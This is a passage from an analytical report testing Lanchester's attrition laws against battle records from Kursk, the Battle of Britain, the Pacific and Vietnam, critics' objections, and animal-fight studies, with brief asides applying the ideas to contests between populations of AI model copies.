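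Adding parameters has not settled which law fits best. *Fitting Heterogeneous Lanchester Models on the Kursk Campaign* (2019), which models the effects of tanks and artillery separately, reports an R² of 1 over 14 days but, by its own count, uses 102 parameters. There are only 28 daily totals for tank losses, 14 for each side, so a perfect fit with that many parameters is no evidence for the equations.

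Liang and colleagues use far fewer parameters at any one time, with one effectiveness value for each side, re-estimated daily. At Kursk, all six of their R² values for the square law are negative, from −0.10 to −9.96, so guessing the average daily loss would have worked better. The predicted strengths were still within about 3% of the real ones on average, because neither army lost much of its total strength in a day. Their own alternative performs better, but it forecasts each side's strength from that side's own past, so it cannot show how much an advantage in numbers helps. In its simplest form, it amounts to assuming that a side will lose the same percentage tomorrow as it lost today.

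The Dupuy Institute's *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019) reports that Lanchester's equations failed when tested against both databases. Hartley and Robert Helmbold, the American analyst who helped translate Osipov, tested the square law on the Inchon–Seoul campaign of 1950, during the Korean War. It did not fit, even when they split the campaign into three phases with different effectiveness values. They concluded that the square law was neither proven nor disproved, and that nobody should use it as a general model of attrition in war.

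### Comparisons across many battles

Researchers without daily records can compare the starting strengths and total losses of many battles, as Osipov did. According to Pincombe and colleagues, he based his exponent of 3/2 on the observation that a side's casualties in large battles seemed to grow with the square root of its own numbers.

Gaston Bodart's lexicon of battles from 1618 to 1905 made much larger samples possible. The American analyst Willard studied the same period, and in 1990 Charles Allen tested the laws on 1,080 land battles from Bodart's list. The logarithmic law fit Allen's data better than either of Lanchester's laws.

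Rubio-Campillo (2016), in *Model Selection in Historical Research Using Approximate Bayesian Computation*, reanalysed Allen's data using Bayesian methods to compare four models. Three were the square, linear and logarithmic laws, and the fourth was a logarithmic law in which both armies grow less effective as they tire. He divided the battles into four periods and simulated each model a million times per period. Each simulation started from the historical army sizes, drew a random effectiveness ratio for every battle and stopped when one side had suffered its historical losses. He kept the simulations that came closest to the recorded casualties and counted how many came from each model.

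The square law never appeared among the models Rubio-Campillo selected. When he kept only the closest 500 simulations, the fatigue model fit best in every period, and the plain logarithmic law appeared only in the seventeenth century. When he kept more simulations, the logarithmic and linear laws did better. The square law did not fit better in later centuries, although he had expected it to as the range of weapons increased.

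His evidence against the square law is stronger than his evidence for fatigue. In his equations, fatigue slows both armies by the same factor, so it hardly changes the relation between their losses, which is all the comparison uses. The fatigue model may have fit better because it removes soldiers in smaller steps and so can stop closer to the historical figure. How he labelled the armies may also have favored both versions of the logarithmic law. He always gave the same label to the side that lost the smaller percentage, and under the logarithmic law that percentage depends only on effectiveness.

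From 1961 onwards, Helmbold developed a different approach, which he summarised in *The Key to Victory* in 2021. He used the square law's solution to define several parameters that describe a battle, but calculated them from recorded strengths and losses, so they remain usable even if the law is wrong. The most important is the defender's advantage. When losses are small, it is approximately the square root of the ratio of the attacker's percentage loss to the defender's. If the attacker loses 9% and the defender 4%, the defender's advantage is 1.5. A second parameter, bitterness, is roughly the geometric mean of the two percentages, here 6%.

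Helmbold found that the defender's chance of winning rises along an S-shaped curve as this advantage increases. The advantage predicts victory much better than the force ratio, which he considers untrustworthy. It varies widely from one battle to the next, but its average has barely changed since 1600.

But a commander can estimate the force ratio before a battle, whereas the advantage can be calculated only afterwards, because it depends on losses. Defeat may also cause some of those losses, since a fleeing army is easy to kill. Helmbold's finding shows that numbers alone predict victory badly, but it does not give a commander a better forecast.

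Numbers also seem to play a small role in other large samples of battles. The Dupuy Institute plotted force ratios against exchange ratios for hundreds of battles and found mostly noise. The pattern looked much the same for 1600–1900 as for 1904–1991. If long-range weapons had made the square law apply, as Lanchester argued, larger forces should have had a clearer advantage in the later period.

A common military rule of thumb is that an attacker needs three times the defender's numbers. That ratio would offset a ninefold disadvantage in effectiveness under the square law, but only a threefold one under the linear law. Liang and Zhong (2025), in *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule*, add chance to the square law and calculate the attacker's probability of winning. The random element depends on the same two effectiveness values and the current strengths, so it needs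 no extra parameter. They find that the rule's validity depends mainly on the two sides' relative effectiveness and on how many losses each will tolerate, but this result is theoretical and was not fitted to battle records. They also cite work that applies Lanchester models to the war in Ukraine, but give no exponent or measure of fit from it.

### How good data can point to the wrong law

Adding up separate fights can hide the square law even if each fight follows it. Suppose 200 X soldiers face 100 equally effective Y soldiers. If they all fight in one place, X loses one soldier for every two that Y loses. If half of X's soldiers are instead guarding a quiet part of the front, the fighting is 100 against 100 and losses are equal. The campaign totals show X outnumbering Y two to one in both cases, so in the second case an analyst would conclude that the extra soldiers had no effect on the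 exchange ratio, as in the linear law.

Bracken raised this possibility himself. He expected the square law to hold where both sides concentrate their forces, and the linear law where a campaign consists of small engagements in which the larger army usually has no local advantage. Lucas and Dinges got higher scores at Kursk after removing inactive units, which suggests that total numbers were a poor measure of who was fighting. Air campaigns have the same problem because their daily totals also combine many separate fights.

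Analysts also err when they treat effectiveness as constant although it differs between battles. For example, three battles might all follow the square law, with 100 defenders in each. In the first, attackers and defenders are equally effective, and the attacker sends 100 soldiers. In the second, good cover makes the defenders four times as effective as the attackers, so the attacker sends 200. In the third, the defenders are nine times as effective, and the attacker sends 300. At the start, the attackers lose one, two and three soldiers respectively for every defender lost.

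An analyst who assumes that effectiveness was the same in every battle will find that the attackers' exchange ratio worsens in exact proportion to their numerical advantage, as the logarithmic law predicts, although none of the battles followed that law. The false pattern appears because the attacker sends just enough soldiers to match the defence. Real commanders are rarely so precise, but they tend to send more troops where they expect stronger resistance.

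L. R. Speight suggested in 2002 that planning of this kind might explain why the logarithmic law fits so well. Pincombe and colleagues accept that commanders balance their forces, but doubt that this could produce the result at Kursk. They argue that if losses depended on enemy numbers, those numbers should still predict losses better than a side's own numbers do. The argument works if effectiveness stays constant, but it fails in the three battles above. Rubio-Campillo's random effectiveness ratios do not remove the problem, because he draws them without regard to army size.

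To avoid the error, an analyst would need to measure effectiveness separately from losses, or find battles in which the force ratio changed for reasons unrelated to the strength of the defence. The same error could arise with records of cyber attacks. If attackers assigned more AI copies to better-defended networks, extra copies could look useless in the records even if each one helped.

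## Which law fits air combat

Lanchester expected the square law to hold in the air. Several aircraft can attack one, and their pilots can see what they are shooting at, so air combat seems to meet both of the law's conditions. *Geek of the week*, The Strategist's article on Lanchester, also presents the square law as the equation for air combat. But according to *Flotilla Warfare*, the American analysts Morse and Kimball concluded in 1953 that fights between aircraft follow a linear law.

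Few air campaigns left good enough records on both sides to show which law fits. The Dupuy Institute's *The Battle of Britain Data Base* (2019) identifies the German air offensive against Britain in 1940 as an exception. Researchers can reconstruct every day of it from sources such as pilots' kill records, quartermasters' reports of lost aircraft and intercepted German radio messages.

Horwood, MacKay and Price (2014), in *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat*, tested the square law against data from several air campaigns. They concluded that air combat does not follow it and that numbers help the attacker more than the defender. MacKay gave many of the figures in a talk at the University of Oxford and in a set of slides, *Killing Captain Hindsight* (2022).

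### The exchange-ratio test

The simplest test compares the force ratio with the exchange ratio, as Pincombe and colleagues did for Kursk. If the Royal Air Force (RAF) doubles its sorties (flights by single aircraft) relative to the Luftwaffe's, German aircraft losses per British loss should double under the square law and stay the same under the linear law.

MacKay plotted the force ratio and the exchange ratio for each day of the Battle of Britain, and for battles of one to three days in the Pacific war between the United States and Japan. In his talk at the University of Oxford, he reported that the force ratio explained less than 5% of the variance in the exchange ratio in either campaign. On his plots, the force ratio varies about fourfold over Britain and several hundredfold in the Pacific. Under the square law, the exchange ratio should have varied just as widely, so a strong effect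 would have been easy to see.

John Warden, a US Air Force colonel, claimed in his book *The Air Campaign* that the exchange ratio depends exponentially on the force ratio, citing a 1970 study of Korea and the Second World War. When MacKay plotted the Korean data, the force ratio explained less than 10% of the variance. But those data are monthly totals, which he considers too coarse to support any firm conclusion.

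The exchange ratio changed with the size of the battle. MacKay measured size by the geometric mean of the two sides' sorties, which explained 17% of the variance in the Battle of Britain and 30% in the Pacific. By his calculation, chance alone would produce a trend this strong about three times in 1,000 for the Battle of Britain and once in 100,000 for the Pacific. Larger battles favoured the Luftwaffe over Britain and the Americans in the Pacific. Neither the square law nor the linear law predicts this, because both treat the two sides alike.

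### Separate exponents for each side

To measure the imbalance, MacKay let each side's losses depend on powers of both sides' sorties. With R for the RAF's daily sorties and G for the Luftwaffe's, the best fit for the Battle of Britain was

British losses ∝ G^1.12 · R^0.18

German losses ∝ G^0.86 · R^0.00

The first line is close to the square law, but the second is far from it. German losses rose with the number of aircraft the Germans sent, while the number of British sorties made no detectable difference. *Lanchester models and the battle of Britain* (Johnson and MacKay, 2011) had reported nearly the same result for 14 August to 30 October 1940. It also reported that both sides lost a much smaller proportion of their sorties after 15 September.

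The formula 1 + p − q from Bracken's model gives the RAF's numbers an exponent of 1 + 0.00 − 0.18 = 0.82 and the Luftwaffe's numbers an exponent of 1 + 1.12 − 0.86 = 1.26. If both sides doubled their sorties, the RAF would shoot down about 26% fewer German aircraft for each of its own that it lost.

| Campaign | Side that gained from numbers | Exponent | Other side | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
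| Battle of Britain | Germany | 1.3 | Britain | 0.8 |
| Pacific | United States | 1.3 | Japan | 0.9 |
| Korea | United States | 1.2 | North Korea | 0.1 |

MacKay gives margins of error of 0.17 to 0.25 for the individual powers in the Battle of Britain. If the errors are independent, the RAF's exponent is 0.82 ± 0.35 and the Luftwaffe's is 1.26 ± 0.25. Neither is clearly different from the linear law's value of 1, but both are far below the square law's value of 2. The evidence that the two exponents differ from each other is better, because that difference makes large battles favour one side.

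Fagan, Horwood and colleagues (2020) report in *Bootstrapping the Battle of Britain* that an earlier study by members of the group checked this difference by bootstrapping, which draws days at random from the real campaign, with repeats allowed, to build thousands of alternative campaigns. The study confirmed that the Luftwaffe benefited more from large sortie numbers than the RAF did. The method assumes no law of attrition, but it does assume that the days were statistically alike.

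The North Korean exponent of 0.1 would mean that extra aircraft were almost worthless. MacKay does not believe it, because the monthly data leave a very wide margin of error.

### Attack and defence

Horwood and colleagues attribute the difference to the two sides' roles. They think an air force attacking targets on the ground or at sea may gain something from concentrating its aircraft, but one defending those targets gains nothing from it and may even lose by it. They argue that air power theory has obscured this by stressing both the offensive and the massing of aircraft.

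The ambush law is the extreme case, with exponents of 1 and 2 that double the defender's strength. The Battle of Britain exponents give a corresponding advantage of 1.26/0.82, or about 1.5. If conflict between AI systems had the same asymmetry, no single exponent would describe it, and extra copies would help the attacker more than the defender.

MacKay sums up air combat as "80% linear-law, 20% asymmetric". The 20% is close to the share of variance that battle size explained in the Battle of Britain. The other 80% is mostly variation that neither sortie numbers nor the force ratio explains, so it supports the linear law less strongly than MacKay's summary implies. Luck in a series of duels would produce such variation, but so would changes in weather, altitude or the targets of the raids.

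Daily totals probably understate the asymmetry. As in land campaigns, adding up separate fights can push both exponents towards 1, because two identical raids double the sorties and losses without changing the exchange ratio. MacKay infers that any departure from 1 in the totals is probably larger in the individual fights.

The Luftwaffe's exponent of 1.3 could come from adding up individual fights with an exponent close to 2. The RAF's 0.8 is harder to explain this way because adding up fights should not push an exponent below 1, although its margin of error includes values slightly above 1.

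Records of individual fights avoid the problem. MacKay's group later obtained some from Rolling Thunder, the American bombing campaign against North Vietnam, for 1965 to 1968. Usually no more than four or five aircraft took part on each side. In his talk at the University of Oxford, MacKay said that a contrary result would have forced the group to give up much of its argument.

MacKay used a simple linear regression to test whether sending more aircraft tended to cause enemy losses, the sender's own losses or neither. More American F-4 fighters meant more North Vietnamese losses but not more American ones. More F-105 bombers made no difference to either. More North Vietnamese MiG fighters meant more losses among the MiGs themselves. He concluded that the Americans should escort their bombers with plenty of F-4s, while North Vietnam would do better to send 20 aircraft in five groups of four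 than all together.

The Vietnamese result departs from the linear law in one respect. Under that law, extra MiGs would give the Americans more targets but would also shoot down more American aircraft. The regression found no increase in American losses when there were more MiGs, but with so few aircraft in each fight, a modest increase would be hard to detect.

### The Big Wing dispute

During the Battle of Britain, RAF commanders disagreed about how many fighters should attack a raid together. Keith Park's 11 Group did most of the fighting. According to Oldham's *To big wing, or not to big wing, now an answer*, Park usually sent up one or two squadrons of 12 aircraft each, to disrupt a raid without giving the Germans the major battle they wanted. Trafford Leigh-Mallory of 12 Group preferred a "Big Wing" of five or more squadrons, which took a long time to assemble, leaving less time to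 find the enemy.

Lanchester's work was part of the background to the dispute. In *Safety in Numbers*, Mackay and Price (2011) trace the RAF's idea of concentration to principles of war that the British officer J. F. C. Fuller set out in 1916, based partly on Lanchester's theory. They argue that fighter doctrine moved away from that theory between the wars, leaving room for conflicting interpretations of concentration.

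An RAF exponent well above 1 would have supported Leigh-Mallory's argument for the Big Wing. At 0.82, five squadrons that fight one after another are about a third stronger than the same five in a single formation. But at 1.17, the upper end of the margin of error, they are about a quarter weaker. The figures therefore don't support the Big Wing, but they don't prove that Park's small formations were better. They also compare days with many sorties to days with few, rather than large formations to small ones on otherwise similar days.

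Oldham also objects that many RAF sorties never met the enemy, so daily totals do not show how each side performed when they fought. He instead built an agent-based model, a simulation in which every aircraft follows simple rules for finding, attacking and evading the enemy. The main experiment ran 128 combinations of settings 50 times each, with up to 300 British fighters against 1,200 German aircraft.

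The results gave Park's tactics only mixed support, because many other factors also affected the losses. However, Oldham's model assumes that the RAF always makes contact with the raid, which removes one of the main arguments against a Big Wing, that it could arrive too late to fight. Oldham also cites an earlier agent-based model of the 1982 air battle over the Falklands, whose results were consistent with the real conflict. Its scenarios varied the capabilities of the British and Argentine forces, so they are evidence about effectiveness rather than about the exponent.

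### Other explanations of the asymmetry

In most of these campaigns, one side did most of the attacking throughout, so the effect of attacking is hard to distinguish from the effect of that side's pilots, aircraft or tactics. The United States was the side that gained from numbers in the Pacific, Korea and Vietnam. The Battle of Britain is the only one of the four cases in which another country did, so much of the argument that the attacker's role matters depends on that battle.

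Timing alone could explain the Pacific result. If the largest battles came late in the war, after Japan had lost many of its experienced pilots, the exchange ratio would favour the Americans in those battles even if numbers gave no advantage. Comparing large and small battles from the same year would help to separate the two explanations.

On its own, the number of British sorties explains 24% of the variation in German losses, which rise almost in proportion to it. The effect disappears once the fit includes German sorties. Perhaps British numbers made no difference, and the RAF flew more when more Germans came. But if many British sorties met no enemy, German sorties may be the better measure of how much fighting took place, and the fit could then attribute to German numbers an effect that was partly due to British fighters. Records of how many aircraft met in each raid would settle this,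 but Oldham reports that too few exist.

### Winning a campaign without the square law

These doubts concern the size and cause of the asymmetry, and they do not show that the square law describes whole campaigns. Larger air forces do often win, but that can happen without the square law. Suppose two equally effective air forces each lose ten aircraft a day, whatever the force ratio, as they would in a series of duels. If one starts with 1,000 aircraft and the other with 500, and neither gets replacements, the smaller force is gone after 50 days and the larger still has 500.

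Replacement can have the same effect even if the two forces start out equal. Suppose each side loses 10 aircraft a day, but one receives 12 new aircraft a day and the other eight. The first grows by 60 aircraft a month while the second shrinks by 60. The exchange ratio stays at one to one, so it would be wrong to infer the square law from the second side's eventual collapse.

The RAF depended heavily on replacement in 1940. By Oldham's figures, Fighter Command began the battle with 754 front-line fighters and lost more than 1,000 aircraft, while the Luftwaffe began with 2,288 aircraft and lost nearly 1,900. The RAF lost fewer aircraft but a larger share of its starting force, and without replacements it would have run out first. Yet Fagan and colleagues write that the RAF was growing stronger by October. They judge that, given both sides' rates of loss and replacement, the Germans could probably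 have won air superiority only briefly.

Fagan and colleagues also used bootstrapping to estimate how different German decisions would have changed the odds. They gave more weight to days that resembled each alternative plan. Heavier attacks on airfields would have made German air superiority more likely, and an earlier start to the campaign would have made it much more likely.

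## What critics say the equations leave out

Lanchester's equations fit few battles well. Critics mostly attribute this to things real forces do that the equations omit, such as retreating, hiding or getting in each other's way.

### Retreat

In *The Calculus of Conventional War* (1985), Epstein set out to assess the balance of conventional forces without Lanchester's equations. According to *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat*, lecture notes from Florida State University, he seemed alarmed by how much military analysts relied on the equations, although he thought the ambush law might be the most plausible version.

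One of Epstein's objections is that both sides in the equations fight to the death. A real army that is losing too many soldiers can retreat, giving up ground to reduce its losses and gain time. Under the square law, the length of a war depends only on starting numbers and effectiveness, so giving up ground cannot prolong it.

A simple way to account for surrender is to add a break point, the fraction of its force that a side will lose before it gives up. Atkinson, Kress and MacKay (2019) discuss this kind of loss tolerance in *Targeting, Deployment and Loss-Tolerance in Lanchester Engagements*. The effect can be large if the two sides have different break points. Suppose X gives up after losing 10% of its units, while an equally effective Y fights to the last. To win, X needs about 2.3 times Y's numbers under the square law and ten times under the linear law.

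A break point ends a war early, but it does not let an army slow the fighting down. Epstein's own model does. In the version that *Epstein’s Adaptive Model of War* describes, each side has a threshold, the highest daily loss rate it will accept. The attacker also has a prosecution rate P, the share of its force it would lose in a day if the defender stood still. The attacker adjusts P according to the previous day's losses:

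P today = P yesterday × (1 − attacker's loss rate yesterday) / (1 − attacker's threshold)

The attacker therefore presses harder after a day of acceptable losses and eases off after a day of unacceptable ones. The defender holds its ground until its losses pass its own threshold, and then retreats at a speed W, which cannot exceed Wmax:

attacker's loss rate today = P today × (1 − W/Wmax)

If the defender retreats at full speed, the fighting stops. Otherwise, the defender's losses follow from the attacker's losses and an exchange ratio that the analyst chooses.

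Two examples from the notes show the effect of the thresholds. In both, each side starts with 500,000 units, and the attacker loses 1.1 units for every unit the defender loses. In the first, the attacker accepts losses of 60% a day and the defender 30%, and P starts at 10%. After a week, the attacker has about 2,400 units left and the defender about 48,000. In the second, both sides accept losses of only 10% a day, and P starts at 20%. After a week, the attacker still has about 164,000 units and the defender about 194,000.

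The thresholds change the pace of the war and the amount of ground lost, but not the winner of a fight to the finish. With a constant exchange ratio of 1.1, which gives the linear law, the defender has about 45,000 units left when the last attacker falls, however long that takes. The notes also include a version in which the exchange ratio is proportional to the number of defenders divided by the number of attackers, which gives the square law. Epstein's model therefore adds retreat to Lanchester's laws, but the analyst still has to decide how the exchange ratio depends on numbers.

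### Crowding

Epstein also objected that the square law has no diminishing returns to superior numbers. If X and Y are equally effective, X's losses for each unit Y loses rise in proportion to Y's numerical advantage, without limit. X loses ten units for each one Y loses when outnumbered ten to one, and 100 when outnumbered 100 to one. On a real battlefield, the hundredth attacker may have nowhere to stand or no clear shot. The Dupuy Institute reports that its founder, Trevor Dupuy, also found a limit to the value of superior numbers.

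The lecture notes make the same criticism about diminishing returns of the linear law, but it does not apply there because extra units do not improve the exchange ratio at all under that law.

An exponent between 1 and 2 answers the objection about crowding. In Bracken's form of the equations, the exchange ratio grows with the force ratio raised to the power α − 1, where α is the exponent. With Osipov's exponent of 3/2, outnumbering the enemy 100 to one gives an exchange ratio of only ten to one. The exponent describes crowding but doesn't explain it, so a value from one battlefield may not suit another with more room. Where possible, it is better to work out how many units can reach a target at once and put that limit into the equations.

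### Lack of evidence

J. W. R. Lepingwell raised a more basic objection in 1987. *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat* quotes him as finding "little historical or empirical evidence to support their use". The later studies of Kursk and the Ardennes have done little to change that. Lepingwell still thought the equations were "useful as a heuristic for thinking about combat interactions", as long as analysts kept their limits in mind.

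In 2002, Bellany applied the laws to wars between unequal opponents. He advised a large but weakly armed force to seek fights where it can aim, and a well-armed force that wants to avoid casualties to keep its distance.

Bellany's advice requires only that aimed fire makes numbers more valuable by some amount. But someone who wants to know whether 70% of the world's compute gives an advantage of two to one or five to one needs the exponent, which a heuristic cannot supply.

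### How forces fight

The military analyst Stephen Biddle argues that numbers and equipment explain less than force employment, the doctrine and tactics an army fights with. His best-known evidence comes from the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition of 795,000 troops defeated a large Iraqi army and lost only 240 troops. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), Biddle reports that the best published forecast of coalition casualties was about three times too high, and that some official forecasts were more than 200 times too high.

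Biddle attributes the result to Iraqi mistakes that allowed skilled coalition troops to get the most from their advanced weapons. Better technology does not fully explain it, since US Marines fought with tanks from the 1960s and lost fewer of them than the US Army lost of its modern tanks.

He tested this with computer simulations of the Battle of 73 Easting, which the Institute for Defense Analyses and the US Army had reconstructed in detail. The Iraqis had made two important errors. They had parked their tanks behind mounds of sand instead of digging them in, and their outposts had failed to warn them of the attack. In the simulations, he corrected these errors or took away American advantages.

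| Iraqi errors | American technology | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Poor positions and no warning, as in the real battle | Full | 2 |
| Poor positions only | Full | About 2 |
| No warning only | Full | 5 |
| Neither | Full | Almost 50 |
| Poor positions and no warning | No thermal sights | 16 |
| Poor positions only | No thermal sights | 39 |
| Poor positions and no warning | No thermal sights or air supremacy | 40 |

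The thermal sights could pick out a tank through a sandstorm at long range, but not one below ground level. A well-prepared defender stayed down until the Americans were close, which removed the advantage of the sights. Correcting only one error did not help, because either error alone let the Americans win easily.

When the simulation corrected both errors, Iraqi losses fell from 86 vehicles to about 30, and the number of vehicles the Americans destroyed for each one they lost fell from 43 to about 0.6. The exchange ratio changed roughly seventyfold, although both sides had the same vehicles. Under the square law, the weaker side would need more than eight times the numbers to offset a change that large in relative effectiveness.

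The simulations probably exaggerate what a defender can gain from digging in and posting sentries. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, explains that the program gives troops American levels of skill unless the analyst adds errors. The simulated defenders who did so well therefore had Iraqi equipment but were far more skilled than the real Iraqi crews. Biddle was replying to critics such as Daryl Press, who argued that skill or technology alone would have been enough for a one-sided victory. Press cited a battle at Burqan where Marines with older equipment beat an Iraqi attack without loss. Biddle answered that the Marines were defending there, whereas most of the ground war consisted of attacks on prepared positions, where attackers normally suffer far heavier losses.

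In *Military Power*, Biddle (2006) extends the argument to twentieth-century land warfare. He describes a "modern system" of fighting in which troops use cover, spread out, move in small independent units and combine different weapons. Armies that master it can survive modern firepower. An army that hasn't mastered it may gain little from extra soldiers, because it loses them before it can use its numbers. He also reports that political scientists' standard measures of military capability predict the results of fighting no better than a coin flip.

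According to the Washington Examiner, Biddle tested his theory on three historical cases that seemed to favour explanations based on numbers or technology, so its success in them is stronger evidence for it. But *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) finds that relative military capability is the strongest and most consistent predictor of victory in wars between states. The two findings are not directly comparable, because Biddle explains single operations, and a country can lose several operations and still win the war.

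A Lanchester model can represent much of what Biddle describes. Better gunnery raises a side's effectiveness, and cover can turn a square-law fight into an ambush. However, an analyst has to know in advance how both sides will fight to choose the right law and values, and a count of tanks or AI copies does not provide that information.

### Chance

*A New Formulation of Lanchester Combat Theory* calls the equations "inherently deterministic", meaning the same starting numbers always lead to the same result. The paper proposes treating the time needed to kill a target as random. As Taylor noted, the difference matters most when few units fight.

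Suppose two X units face two equally effective Y units under the square law. The equations predict that the two sides will destroy each other. But if units fall one at a time, at least one always survives. After the first loss, two units face one, and the pair has a two-in-three chance of making the next kill and winning without losing a unit.

If three units face two, the square law predicts that the larger side will win with 2.2 units left. But adding up the possible sequences of kills gives the smaller side a 22.5% chance of winning. That chance drops below 1% if 30 units face 20, even though the force ratio is the same. Under the linear law, which describes one-on-one duels, the smaller side's chance falls more slowly as the forces grow, from 31% with three against two to about 8% with 30 against 20.

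Large numbers make the equations more reliable only if the chance events are largely separate. The US National Academies similarly say that simple attrition laws for large forces depend on many small events, such as ambushes and withdrawals, averaging out. Copies of one AI model could violate this condition. If each of 1,000 copies has its own 1% risk of failure, about ten will fail. If they all share a flaw that an attacker has a 1% chance of finding, the average is also ten, but usually none will fail and occasionally all will. Adding more copies does not average out this kind of correlated failure.

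### Adding what is missing

Modellers have answered many objections by extending the equations. Randow, Allaire and colleagues (2026) trace some of this work in *Modeling drone swarms with a PDE extension of Lanchester’s laws*. Seth Bonder looked for ways to define and measure attrition rates. In the 1970s, Taylor and his collaborators let effectiveness change during a fight to represent weather, fatigue, supplies and morale. Protopopescu and colleagues later added movement across a battlefield, so units no longer had to start within range of the whole enemy force.

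Some of these additions affect the result less than one might expect. For example, fatigue that weakens both sides equally prolongs the fight but doesn't change the winner or the number of survivors.

MacKay adds support units, which make the fighting units more effective but do not fight themselves. If effectiveness is proportional to the number of support units per fighting unit, a side is strongest under the square law when half its units are in support. MacKay also lets the benefit grow more slowly, at a rate set by an adjustable parameter.

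In the Ardennes, the Allies had about 0.8 support units per fighting unit, compared with about 0.5 for the Germans. MacKay assumes that the Allied ratio was the best possible and uses this assumption to set the model's parameter. He then calculates that switching to the German ratio would have reduced the Allies' effectiveness by about 2%. The result illustrates the model but cannot show that the Allies chose well, because he assumed that they did.

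Models with adjustable exponents have a similar weakness. MacKay concludes that they are of little use for predicting a particular battle, because studies of different battles have produced an enormous variety of best-fitting values. Hartley's values for a range of battles, p = 0.45 and q = 0.75, give an exponent of 0.7, which would mean that an army gains strength by splitting up.

A flexible model can still make predictions if analysts set its values before the fight, for example by measuring how often crews hit their targets in trials. At 73 Easting, American crews hit with 85% of their shots, better than the peacetime standard on a firing range. Trials would therefore have been a reasonable guide to that battle, but a poor one to a battle against well-hidden tanks, where the crews would have had far fewer targets to shoot at.

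Few modellers seem to run such tests. A writer for the Dupuy Institute recalls meetings in 1987 where people argued that they didn't have the time or money to validate their models, although he considers Cold War budgets luxurious by today's standards.

### Which objections apply to machines

Critics say the equations leave out fear, fatigue and morale. Software does not tire or panic, so a fight to the last unit may be more realistic for AI copies than for soldiers. But armies also retreat because they expect to do better later. An AI system could stop fighting and hide for the same reason, so Epstein's objection about retreat could still apply.

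Biddle's argument is partly about people. He believes many armies cannot master the modern system because it is complex and has political and social drawbacks. The Washington Examiner gives the example of an autocratic government that does not trust its junior officers to act on their own. Copies of one AI model share their abilities, so a side would not have to train each copy. Two different models could still differ greatly in skill, and hiding would protect a machine as well as it protects a soldier.

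Crowding and limited detection do not depend on psychology. A thousand AI copies attacking the same server may have only a few ways in, in which case most of the copies would add nothing. In *Dispersed combat as mass action with finite search* (2016), Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce report that simulated losses change substantially when units can no longer detect every enemy. They caution that their simulations cover only small forces, so the effect might not carry over to large ones.

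Lepingwell's complaint about evidence is even more serious for AI, because there are no records of wars between AI populations. Developers could partly make up for this by running the same contest between copies thousands of times and changing only the number on one side, which historians cannot do with battles. But the results would apply only to the kinds of attack and defence that the developers had thought to include.

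## Experiments and observations on fighting animals

Fights between animals avoid several of the problems with battle records. An experimenter can choose how many fighters each side has, repeat the fight many times and change the terrain. No commander sends extra troops where he expects more resistance, so the numbers do not depend on the strength of the defence. Ants and termites suit this work especially well because they will fight to the death in a laboratory dish.

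### Army ants and slave-makers

Nigel Franks and Lucas Partridge of Bath University introduced Lanchester's laws to biology in 1993. *A show of force in the colonies* (O'Connell, 1993) describes their hypothesis, which links each law to a different kind of ant. Army ants raid the nests of other social insects and eat the occupants. Up to 200,000 ants may join a raid against a few thousand defenders, and most of the raiders are small workers that fight poorly as individuals. If many raiders can attack one defender at once, the square law applies, and a colony does better to raise many small workers than a few large ones.

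Slave-making ants capture ants of other species, which outnumber them. The raiders release chemicals that resemble their victims' alarm signals, and the resulting confusion lets them fight the defenders one at a time. Being outnumbered then matters less than it would if several defenders could attack each raider at once.

Army ants would probably win their raids under either law, but their losses would differ. If 200,000 of them attacked 4,000 equally good defenders, they would lose 4,000 ants under the linear law and only about 40 under the square law. Testing which law applies therefore requires counting the dead. In *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals*, Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons (2003) knew of no study that had checked the laws against deaths in animal fights.

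Biologists had instead looked for behaviour that would make sense if the square law held. In *Ant wars*, Whitehouse and Jaffe (1996) found that when leaf-cutting ants from two nests met, the colonies stopped recruiting medium and large workers and sent mainly small ones. They suggested that the ants follow the square law against other ants and keep their large soldiers to defend the nest against bigger animals. But Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons point out that in some other species the large workers are the most likely to fight. They add that many pressures besides war affect worker size, so small workers are weak evidence for any law of attrition.

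### Which groups join fights and which groups win

Studies of chimpanzees have a similar weakness. When researchers played recordings of a strange male's call to wild chimpanzees, only parties with at least three adult males approached, according to the review *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*. *Chimpanzees and the mathematics of battle* (Wilson, Britton and Franks, 2002) reports that a model based on the square law predicted the animals' willingness to enter a contest. The review puts the numerical advantage at which they will enter at about 1.5 to one.

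Calls and approaches show what risks chimpanzees will take, not how many would die in a fight. If a group outnumbers equally good opponents by 1.5 to one and fights to the finish, it loses about 25% of its members under the square law and 67% under the linear law. To keep its losses to 25% under the linear law, it would need almost four times the enemy's numbers. Researchers could therefore infer the law from the threshold only if they already knew what losses chimpanzees would accept. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons also note that the data rule out a model in which group size has no effect, but that Wilson and colleagues did not try exponents below 2.

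In most studied species, the larger group usually wins. *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* examines an exception, the vervet monkey. Larger vervet groups spread out over more ground, and more dispersed groups won less often. In the study's mathematical model, difficulty coordinating can cancel the advantage of numbers. Green, Thompson and Cant (2022), in *Fighting force and experience combine to determine contest success*, analysed 19 years of fights between groups of banded mongooses. The number of males and the age of the oldest male had the strongest effects on the chance of winning, possibly because old males have fought so often.

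These findings show that numbers help, but numbers would help whether the exponent was 1 or 2. Ashton, Kennedy and Radford (2020), in *Interactions with conspecific outsiders as drivers of cognitive evolution*, therefore overstate the evidence when they write that Lanchester's laws operate "across a wide range of taxa".

In *Can Lanchester's Laws Help Explain Interspecific Dominance in Birds?*, Shelley, Tanaka and colleagues (2004) watched ten Australian bird species compete for food at a locust trap. Larger species usually dominated smaller ones in one-on-one encounters, and there was no sign that smaller birds could reverse this by arriving in large numbers. But birds that gave way at the trap were still alive, so this negative result does not test a law about deaths.

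### How close combat differs from gunfire

Lanchester's equations describe weapons such as rifles, which kill enemies but do not stop bullets. An ant with strong jaws kills faster and is also harder to kill. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons allow for this by raising effectiveness to a power λ, just as Lanchester raised numbers to a power. With α again as the exponent on numbers, X's strength becomes

a^λ · x^α

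Lanchester's laws have λ = 1. If λ is 2 and α is 1, fighters twice as effective as their enemies can match four times their own number.

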